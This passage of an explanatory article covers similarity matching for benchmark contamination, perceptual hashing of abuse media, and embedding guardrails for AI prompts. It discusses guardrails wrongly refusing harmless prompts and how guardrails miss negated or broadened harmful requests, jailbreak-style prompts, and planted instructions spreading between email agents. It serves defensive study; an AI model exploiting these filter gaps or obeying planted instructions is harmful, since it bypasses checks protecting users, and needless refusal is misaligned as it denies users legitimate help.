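| Close non-duplicates | 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

(For MuSR and ZebraLogic, the table shows one of several kinds of semantic duplicate.)

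On MuSR, semantic duplicates raised the score by about 20 points, as much as exact copies did. The unseen half of the benchmark gained as much as the seen half, so removing only the items that match particular questions would understate the effect on the whole benchmark. The effect on ZebraLogic was small, and some combinations of changes lowered the score. On MBPP, the unseen half gained 7.2 points, but each score has a standard error of 3.4 points, so that gain could be due to chance.

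The close non-duplicates brought no clear gain on any benchmark, which suggests that a similar topic isn't enough to raise scores. For MuSR this is weak evidence, because even the closest chunks had a cosine of only about 0.4. The duplicates also came with step-by-step solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. Some of the gain comes from the quality of these solutions, since the score after training on exact copies was 82.5% when GPT-4.1 mini wrote them, rather than 87.1%.

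A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. If 40% of the top 0.1% of matches are duplicates, then about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP exercise. The team applied this rate to MuSR, mixing four duplicates of each of 125 stories into a set of 10,000 examples. Olmo 3 and two Qwen models ended up scoring 10–11 points higher on the unseen stories than they did after training on clean data. But the rate comes from short, common programming exercises, and the team had found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 also arose because the model trained on clean data got worse, falling from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth pass through the data.

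None of these experiments compared the two directions. The synthetic duplicates were all meant to be equivalent to the originals, so it is unknown how much more a covering task raises the score than a partial one. The ZebraLogic control comes closest to such a comparison, because most of the near matches in that search were much easier puzzles of the same type. Training on the closest chunks lowered the score by 14 points. That fits the idea that training on an easier task doesn't help a model solve a harder one, but a drop that large suggests the training also did other damage.

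### Earlier work on rephrased and overlapping text

Researchers knew before the Olmo study that string matching misses reworded questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword test questions until an n-gram filter no longer matched them. They then trained Llama 2 13B, a small model for its time, on the reworded questions. Its score rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. This contamination was extreme, with the whole test set in the training data and 16 passes through it for MMLU, so the gains don't show how much contamination usually raises scores.

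N-gram filters can also wrongly flag different questions as duplicates. In one case, two different algebra questions matched because both offered the same four answers, from "True, True" to "False, True".

Their remedy, an early version of the search that Spiesberger's team used, took the closest training items by cosine similarity and asked GPT-4 whether any of them reworded the test question. It found that 8–18% of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, overlapped with two popular pretraining collections. Whether two texts reword each other is a symmetric question. This suited the items they had made by rewording, but the method doesn't check for training tasks that are more general than the test task.

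A year later, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) compared four string-based measures in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*. All four are directed, meaning that they measure how much of the test question occurs in the training data. Unlike Jaccard similarity, they therefore don't depend on the length of the training documents.

Suppose a question has 40 tokens, and runs of 8, 10 and 12 tokens from it appear in three unrelated documents. Adding up all the matches gives a score of 30/40 = 0.75, while counting only the longest gives 12/40 = 0.3. Counting only the longest match worked better overall, partly because scattered stock phrases then don't add up to a high score.

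Singh and colleagues judged the measures with a method called ConTAM, which subtracts a model's score on the questions that a measure marks as clean from its score on the whole benchmark. If a model gets 70% of 1,000 questions right but only 65% of the 800 clean ones, the estimated gain from contamination is 5 points. They looked for measures and thresholds that reveal a large gain, and found that the best threshold depended on the model and the benchmark. Requiring matching runs longer than eight tokens missed too much contamination. The estimate is only a correlation, though, since questions that appear online may also be easier.

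A high share of matching words doesn't show that the training text answers the question. Ravaut's survey distinguishes text that contains only the question from text that also contains the answer, but measures of word overlap can give the two the same score.

String matching has become more flexible since then. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that searches 1.4 trillion tokens and allows for replaced, added or missing words. They split each test question into all its runs of ten tokens and compute

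η = (runs with a match of at least 0.6 in the training text) / (all runs)

A question counts as contaminated if η, the fraction of its 10-token runs that have a match in the training data, is at least 0.8. A 25-token question has 16 runs, so at least 13 need a match. The score is directed and uses two thresholds, one for each run and one for the whole question.

Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and the flexible search added 36. Yoneda and colleagues checked the additions by hand and judged 29 to be real contamination. In 11 cases, the training text had the same problem with different numbers. For example, a test question gave the sum and difference of two numbers as 25 and 11, while the training text gave them as 139 and 19 and included a worked solution.

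The tool compares texts word by word, so it can't match even "U.S." with "United States", let alone two cake problems worded differently. That may be why there were only thirty-six extra flags, which seems few compared with the duplicates in the Olmo data.

### Thresholds in recent reports

Developers who use embeddings choose different thresholds. The 2023 dataset Open-Platypus used 0.80. *From Amateur to Master* (Neema, Mukherjee et al., 2025) used a language model to write textbooks on subjects in which small models did badly on MMLU. It removed any text whose cosine similarity with MMLU content was above 0.9, then trained the small models on the rest, which raised their scores in those subjects by about 3 points. A paragraph that scored 0.85 would have stayed in even if it answered an MMLU question.

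Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, which describes a cybersecurity model made at Cisco. They tried thresholds starting at 0.75 and settled on 0.8, because texts about security share so much vocabulary that unrelated ones score high. They also set an upper limit of 0.95, reasoning that exact matching already catches anything closer. This could miss a close paraphrase that scores 0.96 but shares few long runs of words with the original.

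They checked some of the matches with a language model. These are the shares of each benchmark that the two methods flagged:

| Training data | Benchmark | Cosine | Cosine and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca | GSM8K (school maths) | 90.6% | 0.8% |
| Tülu 3 | GSM8K (school maths) | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| Tülu 3 | HumanEval (Python) | 100% | 46.3% |
| Tülu 3 | CyberMetric-500 (security) | 28.0% | 0.6% |
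| Primus-Reasoning | CTIBench-RCM (security) | 91.5% | 74.9% |

Primus-Reasoning is a useful check because its makers built it from CTIBench tasks, and both methods found the overlap. Elsewhere, cosine similarity flagged far more matches than the judge confirmed. The judge may have undercounted because it checked only some of the matches and looked for paraphrases and near-duplicates, not for training tasks that cover the test task. Even so, a developer who relied on cosine similarity alone would have concluded that OpenOrca contains most of GSM8K.

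The same threshold can also give very different results with another embedding model. A cosine threshold of 0.8 flagged every HumanEval problem here but removed only 0.2% of the MBPP duplicates in the Olmo study.

### When the passage only teaches the subject

Some of these matches arguably aren't contamination. SoftMatcha 2 flagged an MMLU question about how charges flow in direct current because the training text contained a plain statement, in almost the same words, that they flow in one direction. Yoneda's team counted this as contamination because the overlap could make the test unfair. But a model can hardly learn a fact without reading it somewhere, and removing every sentence that answers an exam question would remove much of the text that teaches what the exam is meant to test.

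In a similar case from the Cisco report, the embedding search matched a benchmark question about preventing SQL injection, a common attack on databases, with a short article recommending that programmers check user input. A security model should learn from articles like that.

Programming has borderline cases too. One MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training item asks for the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second, so the judge labelled the pair a subset. But finding that replacement is most of the exercise, so a student who already knew the standard algorithm would still show skill by solving it.

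Spiesberger and colleagues reply that the gains are "shallow" if they don't carry over to related benchmarks. Their evidence for this is mixed. The related benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it before and after training, and the one for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions. HumanEval, the control for MBPP, was a much closer match, and the gain did carry over to it. The HumanEval score rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like the result of learning to program than of learning a test.

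Whether a training text that covers a benchmark question counts as contamination therefore depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If the benchmark tests factual knowledge, text that states the facts is legitimate, but a copy of the question with its answer key is not. If it tests the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, a worked solution to a more general problem contaminates the question even if no words match. In safety evaluations, a model that has learned from a textbook how to make a toxin has that knowledge, so a high score on that question is accurate. But a model trained on corrections of the myths in TruthfulQA may still repeat other myths, so a high score could overstate how truthful it is.

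### Checks on safety evaluations

Anthropic's 2026 *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports many safety evaluations and capability scores. *Benchmark Contamination*, a web page summarizing how the card handles leaked answers, describes checks on capability benchmarks. Anthropic filters the training data, using image hashes as well as text, but some leakage is inevitable because public benchmarks draw on open-source code, papers and exams. For SWE-bench, in which models fix real software bugs, a version of Claude compares each fix with the official one and scores how likely the fix is to have been memorized.

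Comparing answers in this way can catch a model that recites a solution. It would probably miss the kind of gain found in the MuSR experiment, where the model improved just as much on stories whose duplicates it had not been trained on.

Public accounts of similar checks on safety evaluations are harder to find. Filtering is also more awkward there, because developers deliberately train models on harmful requests paired with refusals. A filter that removed everything similar to a refusal test would remove much of the safety training data. A narrower filter would remove only the test prompts and close variants.

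For benchmarks in general, Spiesberger's team recommend also reporting a second benchmark from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. With refusals, this could mean testing the model on a private set of new requests as well as the public prompts. If training raises the refusal rate on the public prompts but not on the private ones, the model has probably learned the public prompts themselves.

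## Matching uploads against known harmful content

Platforms that host pictures and videos compare uploads with lists of material already identified as illegal. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) describes several shared lists for child sexual abuse material, one for terrorist content and one for intimate images posted without consent. These lists contain hashes rather than the files themselves, partly because keeping the files can be a crime.

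A known clip may be a small part of a long upload, or the upload may be a short excerpt from a long known video. A directed score can distinguish these cases, but it can't distinguish propaganda from a news report that shows the same clip, because the matching footage is identical.

More platforms in Britain may soon have to consider hash matching. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament, says that Ofcom recommends it for known child abuse images and for terrorist material. If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom may issue the new codes, which take effect 21 days later. The codes recommend other technology for previously unidentified abuse images, since hash matching can only find images already on a list. *CaseLinker* (2026) points out that a match also does not reveal who made an image or who the victim is.

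### From exact copies to similar pictures

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, is a short code calculated from the exact contents of a file. Two files with the same code are almost certainly identical, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different code. Because websites routinely convert and compress uploads, exact matching misses many copies that look the same. A person may then have to look at each missed copy. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, estimate that there are hundreds of thousands of these repeat exposures a year within Australian law enforcement alone.

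A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that changes little when the picture changes little. In Ofcom's simplified example, a program turns a photo grey, divides it into 25 squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the rest. That gives

01000 01010 01010 01111 11011

Suppose a compressed copy gives

01000 01110 01010 01011 11011

The two fingerprints differ in two places, so their Hamming distance, the number of differing bits, is 2. Swapping them doesn't change the count.

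Microsoft's PhotoDNA, from 2009, is one of the oldest tools of this kind, and Facebook, Twitter and Reddit have used it. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced a free alternative called PDQ. PDQ describes the broad patterns of light and dark in an image with a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, then makes a 256-bit hash by writing 1 for each number above the median and 0 for the others. The hashes of two unrelated images should differ in about 128 bits, and PDQ's developers treat a difference of 30 bits or fewer as a confident match.

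These hashes are not embeddings from a language model. PDQ does fixed arithmetic on pixels, and nobody trained it to recognise what a picture shows. Ofcom's example is that two similar pictures of different hamburgers may match, while two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not. The comparison is nevertheless symmetric, like cosine similarity. In fact, if each 0 in the hash becomes −1, the cosine between two PDQ hashes with a Hamming distance of d is

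cos = 1 − 2d/256

so a distance of 30 is a cosine of about 0.77.

Dalins and colleagues, who worked for the Australian police and Monash University, tested PDQ on 225,887 abuse images from ten investigations. It recognised nearly all images that had only changed format or size, but was much less reliable after heavier alterations. Their tests measured missed copies rather than false matches. However, they found that some hash bits were 1 more often than others, particularly among the abuse images, perhaps because pictures of one kind tend to have similar compositions.

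### Why a longer list needs a stricter threshold

If the 256 bits were independent coin tosses, two unrelated images would have a distance of 30 or less about once in 10³⁸ comparisons. Real images vary far less than that. *MONET* (2026), which describes a dataset for training image generators, reports unrelated images whose pHash values differed by a single bit. pHash is an older 64-bit relative of PDQ. One group of these images showed small objects on plain backgrounds, including a bee, a motocross rider and a coffee mug. *MONET* added a second pass with SSCD, a model trained to give copies of the same image similar embeddings.

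The number of false matches also depends on the length of the list. Suppose a threshold wrongly matches one unrelated pair in ten million. About 1% of innocent uploads will then get a false match against a list of 100,000 hashes, and an innocent upload will get one false match on average against a list of ten million. A threshold that worked well in a small trial can therefore produce more false matches than moderators can review once the platform connects a bigger list.

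*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) measured this trade-off for PDQ and for DINOv2-S, a general image model. The task was to match altered pictures to originals in a registry, so the error rates may differ for abuse material. The paper tested a strict setting that allowed one false match per ten million pairs, and a loose one that allowed one per ten thousand and then checked whether local details of the two pictures agreed.

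| Method and setting | Altered copies found | Queries with a false match |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ, strict | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| DINOv2-S, strict | 61.2% | 0.7% |
| PDQ, loose plus check | 55.9% | 9.6% |
| DINOv2-S, loose plus check | 79.3% | 16.4% |

The learned model was better on both measures at the strict setting. At the loose setting, both methods found more copies but made many more false matches, even with the extra check. The check confirms that two images share content, which doesn't prove that one is a copy of the other.

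For this reason, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes human verification as important when the stakes are high. Ofcom's *draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* recommends reviewing a larger share of matches if the platform has set its matcher to favour recall, or if nobody has verified the hashes on the list.

### The two percentages in vPDQ

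For video, Meta later released vPDQ, which applies PDQ to individual frames, for example one per second. It discards frames with too little detail, such as black screens, and compares the remaining frames of the two videos by Hamming distance. Then it calculates two percentages:

upload matched = upload frames with a match in the stored video / all upload frames

stored matched = stored frames with a match in the upload / all stored frames

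The platform sets a minimum for each, and vPDQ declares a match only if the pair reaches both.

Suppose someone places a known 10-second clip inside a 10-minute upload. At one frame per second, the clip has 10 frames and the upload has 600. If only the clip's own frames match, then 10/600 = 1.7% of the upload matches, and 10/10 = 100% of the stored clip does. If the upload is instead a 10-second cut from a known 10-minute video, 100% of the upload matches and 1.7% of the stored video does.

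| Minimum for upload / stored video | Known clip in a long upload | Excerpt from a long known video |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 80% | Missed | Missed |
| 0% / 80% | Caught | Missed |
| 80% / 0% | Missed | Caught |
| 1% / 1% | Caught | Caught |

The percentages are containment scores, with frames as the features, so they are asymmetric even though each frame comparison is symmetric. A developer can compute them without training a new model.

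The 80%/80% setting only finds videos that are nearly the same throughout. The 1%/1% setting catches both examples, but it would also match two unrelated 10-minute programmes that shared six seconds of opening titles. Running the two one-sided settings and accepting a match from either is a safer way to catch both examples. It still misses a ten-second clip from a known 10-minute video inside another 10-minute video, because the clip is only 1.7% of each. The percentages also ignore the order of the frames, so ten scattered matches count as much as ten consecutive ones.

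### One vector for the whole video

TMK+PDQF, the video tool that Facebook released alongside PDQ, takes 15 frames per second and describes each with the numbers that PDQ would have turned into bits. It averages these numbers over the whole video, and two videos pass the first stage if their averages have a cosine of at least 0.7. Only pairs that pass go on to a second stage, which compares weighted averages that also reflect timing, again with a threshold of 0.7.

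The two vPDQ examples can use the same pair of videos with upload and reference swapped. The cosine is then the same for both, and it may be tiny because a short clip hardly affects a long video's average. If the average vectors of the clip and the other 590 seconds have equal magnitude and are at right angles, the cosine is 0.02, which is too low for any sensible threshold to catch either case.

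TMK+PDQF is still useful for finding complete copies. When Dalins and colleagues ran it on 3,366 abuse videos, it almost perfectly recognised those with changes only to format, size or compression. As with PDQ, heavier changes quickly reduced its performance.

### Finding the shared segment

From December 2022 to April 2023, Meta ran a competition on detecting partial copies of videos. *The 2023 Video Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Pizzi, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, 2023) describes the data and the results. The final round had about 40,000 reference videos and 8,015 query videos, of which 1,840 contained copied footage. Some pairs with no copied footage were deliberately difficult, such as two different cyclists filmed at the same spot.

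The competition had two tasks. For detection, each team supplied up to one embedding per second of video, and the highest similarity between any two embeddings became the score for the pair. This score can catch a short clip in a long upload and the reverse, but because it is symmetric, it doesn't show which video contains the other.

For localization, a system also had to give the start and end of the copied segment in both videos. Kucharczyk's *Meet the winners of the Video Similarity Challenge!* gives an example in which seconds 0.3 to 5.7 of the query come from seconds 24.0 to 29.43 of the reference. Dividing each segment's duration by the length of its video gives directed percentages like vPDQ's, but for one continuous passage.

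Meta's baseline system finds the segment by comparing every second of the query with every second of the reference. A 600-second query and a 10-second reference produce a grid of 6,000 similarities. A copied passage appears as a diagonal line of high values, because the matching seconds follow one another in both videos. The system searches the grid for such lines, so isolated matches count for less.

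| Task | Meta's baseline | LINE CVL | Friendship First | WeChat CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60.5% | 83.6% | 85.1% | 87.2% |
| Localization | 44.1% | 70.4% | 77.1% | 91.5% |

The scores combine precision and recall over all possible thresholds. All three winning teams embedded individual frames, and none found a single embedding for the whole video necessary. The scores probably overstate the systems' performance somewhat, because Meta had created the copies artificially and two of the teams trained a model to recognise edited videos. Pizzi and colleagues say this approach exploited a bias in the data and wouldn't be realistic on a real platform.

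The metric used one ranking of the pairs from all queries, as a platform with a single threshold must. When Pizzi and colleagues ranked the matches for each query separately, scores were 9.4% higher on average and 22.2% higher for the baseline. A system may rank the right video first every time and still need different thresholds for different uploads.

The baseline also had a problem with cosine similarity itself. Nearly blank frames had short embeddings, but cosine ignores length, so blank frames from unrelated videos matched each other strongly. With cosine alone, the baseline failed completely. The remedy was to subtract a penalty for query frames that resemble something in an unrelated collection:

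score = s(query, reference) − 1.2 × s(query, closest unrelated frame)

Suppose two frames have a similarity of 0.90. If the query frame's closest unrelated frame scores 0.70, the result is 0.90 − (1.2 × 0.70) = 0.06. If the frames swap roles and the new query frame's closest unrelated frame scores 0.50, the result is 0.90 − (1.2 × 0.50) = 0.30. The score now changes with which frame is the query, but the difference reflects how ordinary each frame is, not which video contains the other.

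Learned embeddings don't always outperform simpler methods. In *Matching Distorted Video Clips to a Reference Video Database*, Boulderstone (2025) compared several ways of matching short clips against at least 10,000 hours of video. To his surprise, simpler methods without machine learning did better than the neural networks he tried, and a hybrid met his targets for accuracy and speed. Developers should therefore include a simple frame hash in any comparison.

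### The same footage in a news report

Suppose the known 10-second clip comes from a terrorist's recording of an attack. One 10-minute upload is a compilation that praises the attacker, and another is a news programme about the attack. vPDQ matches 1.7% of each upload and 100% of the stored clip. A platform that requires 80% of the upload to match will leave the news programme online, but it will leave the compilation online too. Locating the clip more precisely within each upload doesn't solve this, because it could appear at the same point in both.

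Localization still helps human moderators. Pizzi and colleagues note that a moderator can judge a video more easily when given the time range of the copied footage. The moderator can go straight to the clip and check what the narrator says before and after it. The platform could also store an action with each hash, so that it removes some material automatically and sends other material for review. Automatic removal makes most sense for verified child abuse images, which are illegal in most countries regardless of why someone uploads them.

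Research and counter-speech raise the same difficulty with text. Someone who receives a threat may post it with the words "look what I was sent today". The new post includes every word of the threat, so the threat's containment in it is 100%. The extra words may make the cosine lower than for an exact copy, but a threat followed by more abuse could score just as low. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues found in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) that language models often confused using hateful words with quoting them, and so wrongly flagged counter-speech. Those models are now old, but abuse and counter-speech can still contain the same sentence.

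With memes, the missing context may be a caption. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook, 2020) pairs many hateful memes with harmless ones that have the same picture and a different caption, or the same caption and a different picture. A tool can't tell the two memes in a pair apart if it compares only the part they share. An embedding of picture and caption together at least contains the necessary information. But the two memes still share half their content, so a high cosine similarity with a known hateful meme is weak evidence that a new one is hateful too.

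Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on detecting intimate image abuse recommends hash matching, but the offence depends on consent, which may not be evident from either of the files being compared. The same photograph can be lawful when the person in it posts it and criminal when a former partner does, and even a moderator who examines it closely can't tell which is the case. StopNCII, the list Ofcom uses as its standard, gets around this by taking its hashes from victims, so each entry records that someone objects to the image being shared.

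## Screening prompts and replies against stored examples

Image matching works because people repost the same files. Harmful prompts repeat less, since anyone can ask for the same thing in new words, so a guardrail has to check whether a new prompt is close enough to stored examples. Developers use stored examples in several ways, which differ in how much the decision depends on the similarity score.

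### Four ways to use the examples

In the simplest design, the nearest stored examples decide. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe a system called CaseLaw, which they tested on posts from the Chinese social network RedNote and on a public set of safe and unsafe prompts. It works in four steps:

1. A language model copies out the six to eight most suspicious passages and adds a summary of the main claim, the topic and the style.
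2. An embedding model turns all of this into one embedding, and a search finds the 16 nearest of 40,000 stored cases. Moderators have given each case a risk level.
3. Each stored case has its own threshold, and it votes for its risk level only if its cosine with the new post is at or above that threshold.
4. The risk level with the most votes wins. If no case votes, a person reviews the post.

In a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe posts, the system caught 85.2% of the unsafe ones. When Lu and colleagues skipped the first step and embedded the raw posts, it caught only 64.6%.

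Separate thresholds for each stored case can make matching asymmetric even though cosine is symmetric. Suppose cases A and B have a cosine of 0.8, and their thresholds are 0.9 and 0.7. A new post identical to A matches the stored case B, but a new post identical to B doesn't match the stored case A. This asymmetry doesn't reflect whether one case covers the other, because the researchers set stricter thresholds for cases where the risk is only implied.

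A faster design compares the prompt with only two embeddings, the average of all harmful examples and the average of all harmless ones, and picks the closer. It can fail badly if harmful prompts come in several kinds. Suppose half of them have the embedding (1, 0), half have (0, 1), and all harmless prompts have (0.7, 0.7). The harmful average is (0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as the harmless average. Cosine similarity to the two averages therefore can't separate the classes, even though every harmful prompt is 45 degrees from every harmless one.

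The railway assistant also uses an average, but only over the passages it retrieves for each question, usually three. If one passage answers the question and scores 0.7 while the other two score 0.05, the average is 0.27, and the assistant rejects the question because its cutoff is 0.3. It would accept a question with three vaguely related passages that score 0.35 each. In the first round of tests in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks*, users saw the rejection message unnecessarily. They reported an improvement after the developers added keyword search and changed the model's instructions, but the paper has no error counts for the guardrail.

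A third option is to train a classifier on the embeddings, as Ahmed and colleagues did for Reflex-Guard. The filter first decodes text that someone has encoded to hide it, then computes an embedding of 384 numbers. In the simplest version, a logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The weights let the classifier ignore differences that don't matter for harm, which a plain cosine can't do. The classifier scores each text on its own instead of comparing pairs, so it is neither symmetric nor directed.

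The team tried seven classifiers, including one that takes a vote among the five nearest training prompts. These are the results for four of them at the default threshold, with average times for the whole process:

| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught | Flags that were correct | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HistGradientBoosting | 95.9% | 95.2% | 70 ms |
| LightGBM | 95.8% | 95.1% | 55 ms |
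| Logistic regression | 94.7% | 93.6% | 53 ms |
| Five nearest neighbours | 86.0% | 96.3% | 89 ms |

Reflex-Guard's headline result of 95.9% recall at 37.6 milliseconds combines figures from two different versions. The recall is from HistGradientBoosting, and the time is from LightGBM, measured without the overhead of a full run. Another table in the paper gives 53 milliseconds for HistGradientBoosting and 65 for LightGBM. All four versions are fast enough for a chatbot, and the trained classifiers missed far fewer harmful prompts than the nearest-neighbour vote.

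The accuracy may not carry over to real traffic. All the harmless prompts came from one collection and all the harmful ones from others, so a classifier could score well partly by recognising each collection's style. Some of the figures also contradict each other. A precision of 95.2% implies that HistGradientBoosting wrongly flagged roughly 120 of the 2,000 harmless test prompts at a threshold of 0.25. But Ahmed and colleagues report that no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, which would mean it flagged none. They also report that most prompts from the disguised family of attacks scored between 0.019 and 0.023, below the threshold of 0.03 that supposedly caught them all. A developer should test the 0.03 threshold before relying on it.

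In the fourth design, a language model makes the decision after reading similar past cases. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail built this way for AI agents that search the web and write reports. When it checks a request, a research plan or a draft, it retrieves past cases above a similarity threshold and puts the closest few, with their labels, in the guard model's prompt. The system normally asks a person to confirm the verdict if the guard's confidence is below 0.5, but this limit rises to 0.7 if one of the retrieved cases was fairly severe. A harmless question that resembles a dangerous one is therefore more likely to go to a person, but it isn't blocked automatically.

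With the full guardrail, the defence success rate of five models rose by an average of 16.5 percentage points. For o4-mini it went from 32.4% to 53.7%, while wrongful refusals fell from 13.7% to 6.5%. Huang and colleagues added the guards one stage at a time but didn't test them without the memory, so it is unclear how much the past cases helped. *CARO* (2026), a paper on content moderation, points out that a model with this design can only draw analogies to cases in the database.

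### Broad and narrow examples

Suppose a guardrail's list of things to block includes the general entry "chemical safety". One user asks how to store bleach safely, and another asks how to gas a neighbour. Let the first number in each embedding stand for the topic and the second for the purpose (real embeddings are not this tidy):

chemical safety = (1, 0)

storing bleach = (4, 3)

gassing a neighbour = (4, −3)

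The general entry has a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8 with both requests, so any threshold blocks both or neither. Storing the harmful request itself works better here, because its cosine with the bleach question is (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28.

But a narrow example can fail to match a broader request that includes it. If a user asks for a manual on nine poisonous gases and the list contains only a request about one of them, the two should match, since writing the manual would answer the stored request too. However, averaging dilutes the match, as it does in a long document, and with nine unrelated parts the cosine could be as low as 0.33.

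Chunking helps with long documents because the relevant parts appear in the text. A short prompt can ask for "a manual on poisonous gases" without naming any gas, so it has no chunk about a specific gas and shares few words with a stored example about one. To match the two, the guardrail would need information about which gases such a manual would cover.

Which direction of similarity matters also depends on what the list is for. With a list of harmful requests, the tool should block a prompt if a full answer to it would also answer a stored request. It isn't enough that an answer to the stored request would also answer the prompt, because part of a harmful request can be innocent, such as where to buy a common cleaning product. With a list of approved questions, a full answer to the stored question has to answer everything in the prompt, because a prompt that contains an approved question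 about train brakes may also ask for a phishing email.

CaseLaw's separate thresholds help only partly. A threshold on "chemical safety" strict enough to allow the bleach question would also allow the harmful one, since both have the same cosine with that example. Each threshold sets how close a text must be to match an example, but that distance is the same in every direction. Box embeddings, which represent each item as a region instead of a point, are one attempt to solve this.

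### Opposite meanings, similar scores

"How can I stop someone from scamming my grandmother?" and "How can I scam my grandmother?" share a topic and most of their words. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. An embedding model can therefore do well on similarity benchmarks and still place these two questions close together.

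The best measurements of this problem come from a related tool, a deployed "drift guard" that checks whether a rewritten instruction for an AI agent still means the same as the original. It raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two falls below 0.6. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested the guard on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it caught none. In one, an instruction for doctors to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness became an instruction to administer it, and the cosine similarity was still 0.96.

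A stricter threshold wouldn't have helped much. The altered instructions scored between 0.83 and almost 1, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. Even with the threshold tuned on the test data, the guard's average accuracy on the two groups was at most 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The guard did worst when a rewrite weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity. Of these tests, deleting a condition is the closest to the problem of broad and narrow requests, because it makes an instruction broader. In two sets of texts, a faithful rewrite scored higher than one with a deleted condition 48% and 47% of the time, which is about chance.

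Wording seems to be the main cause. Reversing an instruction often means changing one word, while a faithful restatement can replace nearly every word. In Frias's texts, typical reversals had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest embedding setups ranked the paraphrase as more similar 79–90% of the time. The test sets were small, with ten pairs of each kind, and one person labeled them. But the results suggest that good embeddings capture the difference in meaning, and that wording usually outweighs it in the cosine.

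*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports something similar for models that embed both text and images. Adding "not" to a concept moved its text embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. If both embeddings have length 1, the cosine between them is

1 − 0.31²/2 = 0.95

The embedding encodes the negation, but the similarity score barely changes. A classifier could learn to give more weight to the direction that encodes negation, which is one reason to prefer a trained classifier to matching against the nearest stored example.

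A developer can test for this with pairs of contrasting queries. In NevIR, a search benchmark described in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), each query in a pair has its own correct document, and a model gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing scores 25%, while a model that ignores the negation scores zero because it ranks the same document first both times.

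Being opposite is a symmetric relation, so a directed score is not the obvious remedy here. "Administer the drug" is the opposite of "withhold the drug", and vice versa. Frias also tried an entailment model, which is directed. It ranked faithful rewrites above altered ones 83% of the time on one set of texts, but only 53% of the time on a separately written set.

A guardrail that stores harmful requests may therefore block the question about protecting a grandmother. The railway assistant treats a match as approval, so it would probably accept an instruction to proceed where the rule requires the driver to stop.

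### Harmless prompts that sound alarming

The XSTest benchmark measures how often guardrails block harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a computer process. Two guardrails that reason about the prompt do fairly well on it. The one in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts, and a faster successor in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) flagged 4.0%.

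Reflex-Guard's logistic regression has a similar reported false-alarm rate, 5.4%, but the figures aren't comparable. Its harmless test prompts were ordinary requests, only some of them on sensitive subjects, whereas XSTest's prompts were chosen because they are easy to misread.

The kind of harmless prompt used to set the threshold can greatly affect the results. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. With the threshold set on alarming-sounding harmless prompts, one of them detected harm better than the model's own refusals did, while classifiers trained on embeddings of the same prompts did not. But at that threshold, the activation classifier also flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety training),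 while the model refused only 4% of them. A low false-alarm rate is therefore of little use unless the developer knows which harmless prompts it was measured on.

### When a reply is supposed to copy

Guardrails can also compare a model's reply with the documents it has read. This might catch a planted instruction that spreads from one AI agent to the next, for example when an email assistant reads a message with hidden instructions and repeats them in its reply. Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a public guardrail built for this purpose, in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*.

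DonkeyRail measures shared wording instead of using embeddings. It uses BLEU and METEOR, which come from machine translation research, and ROUGE-L, which comes from summarization research. The guardrail compares the reply with each of ten retrieved emails, keeps the highest value of each measure, and combines the three values into a probability. It raises an alert if the probability is 0.5 or above.

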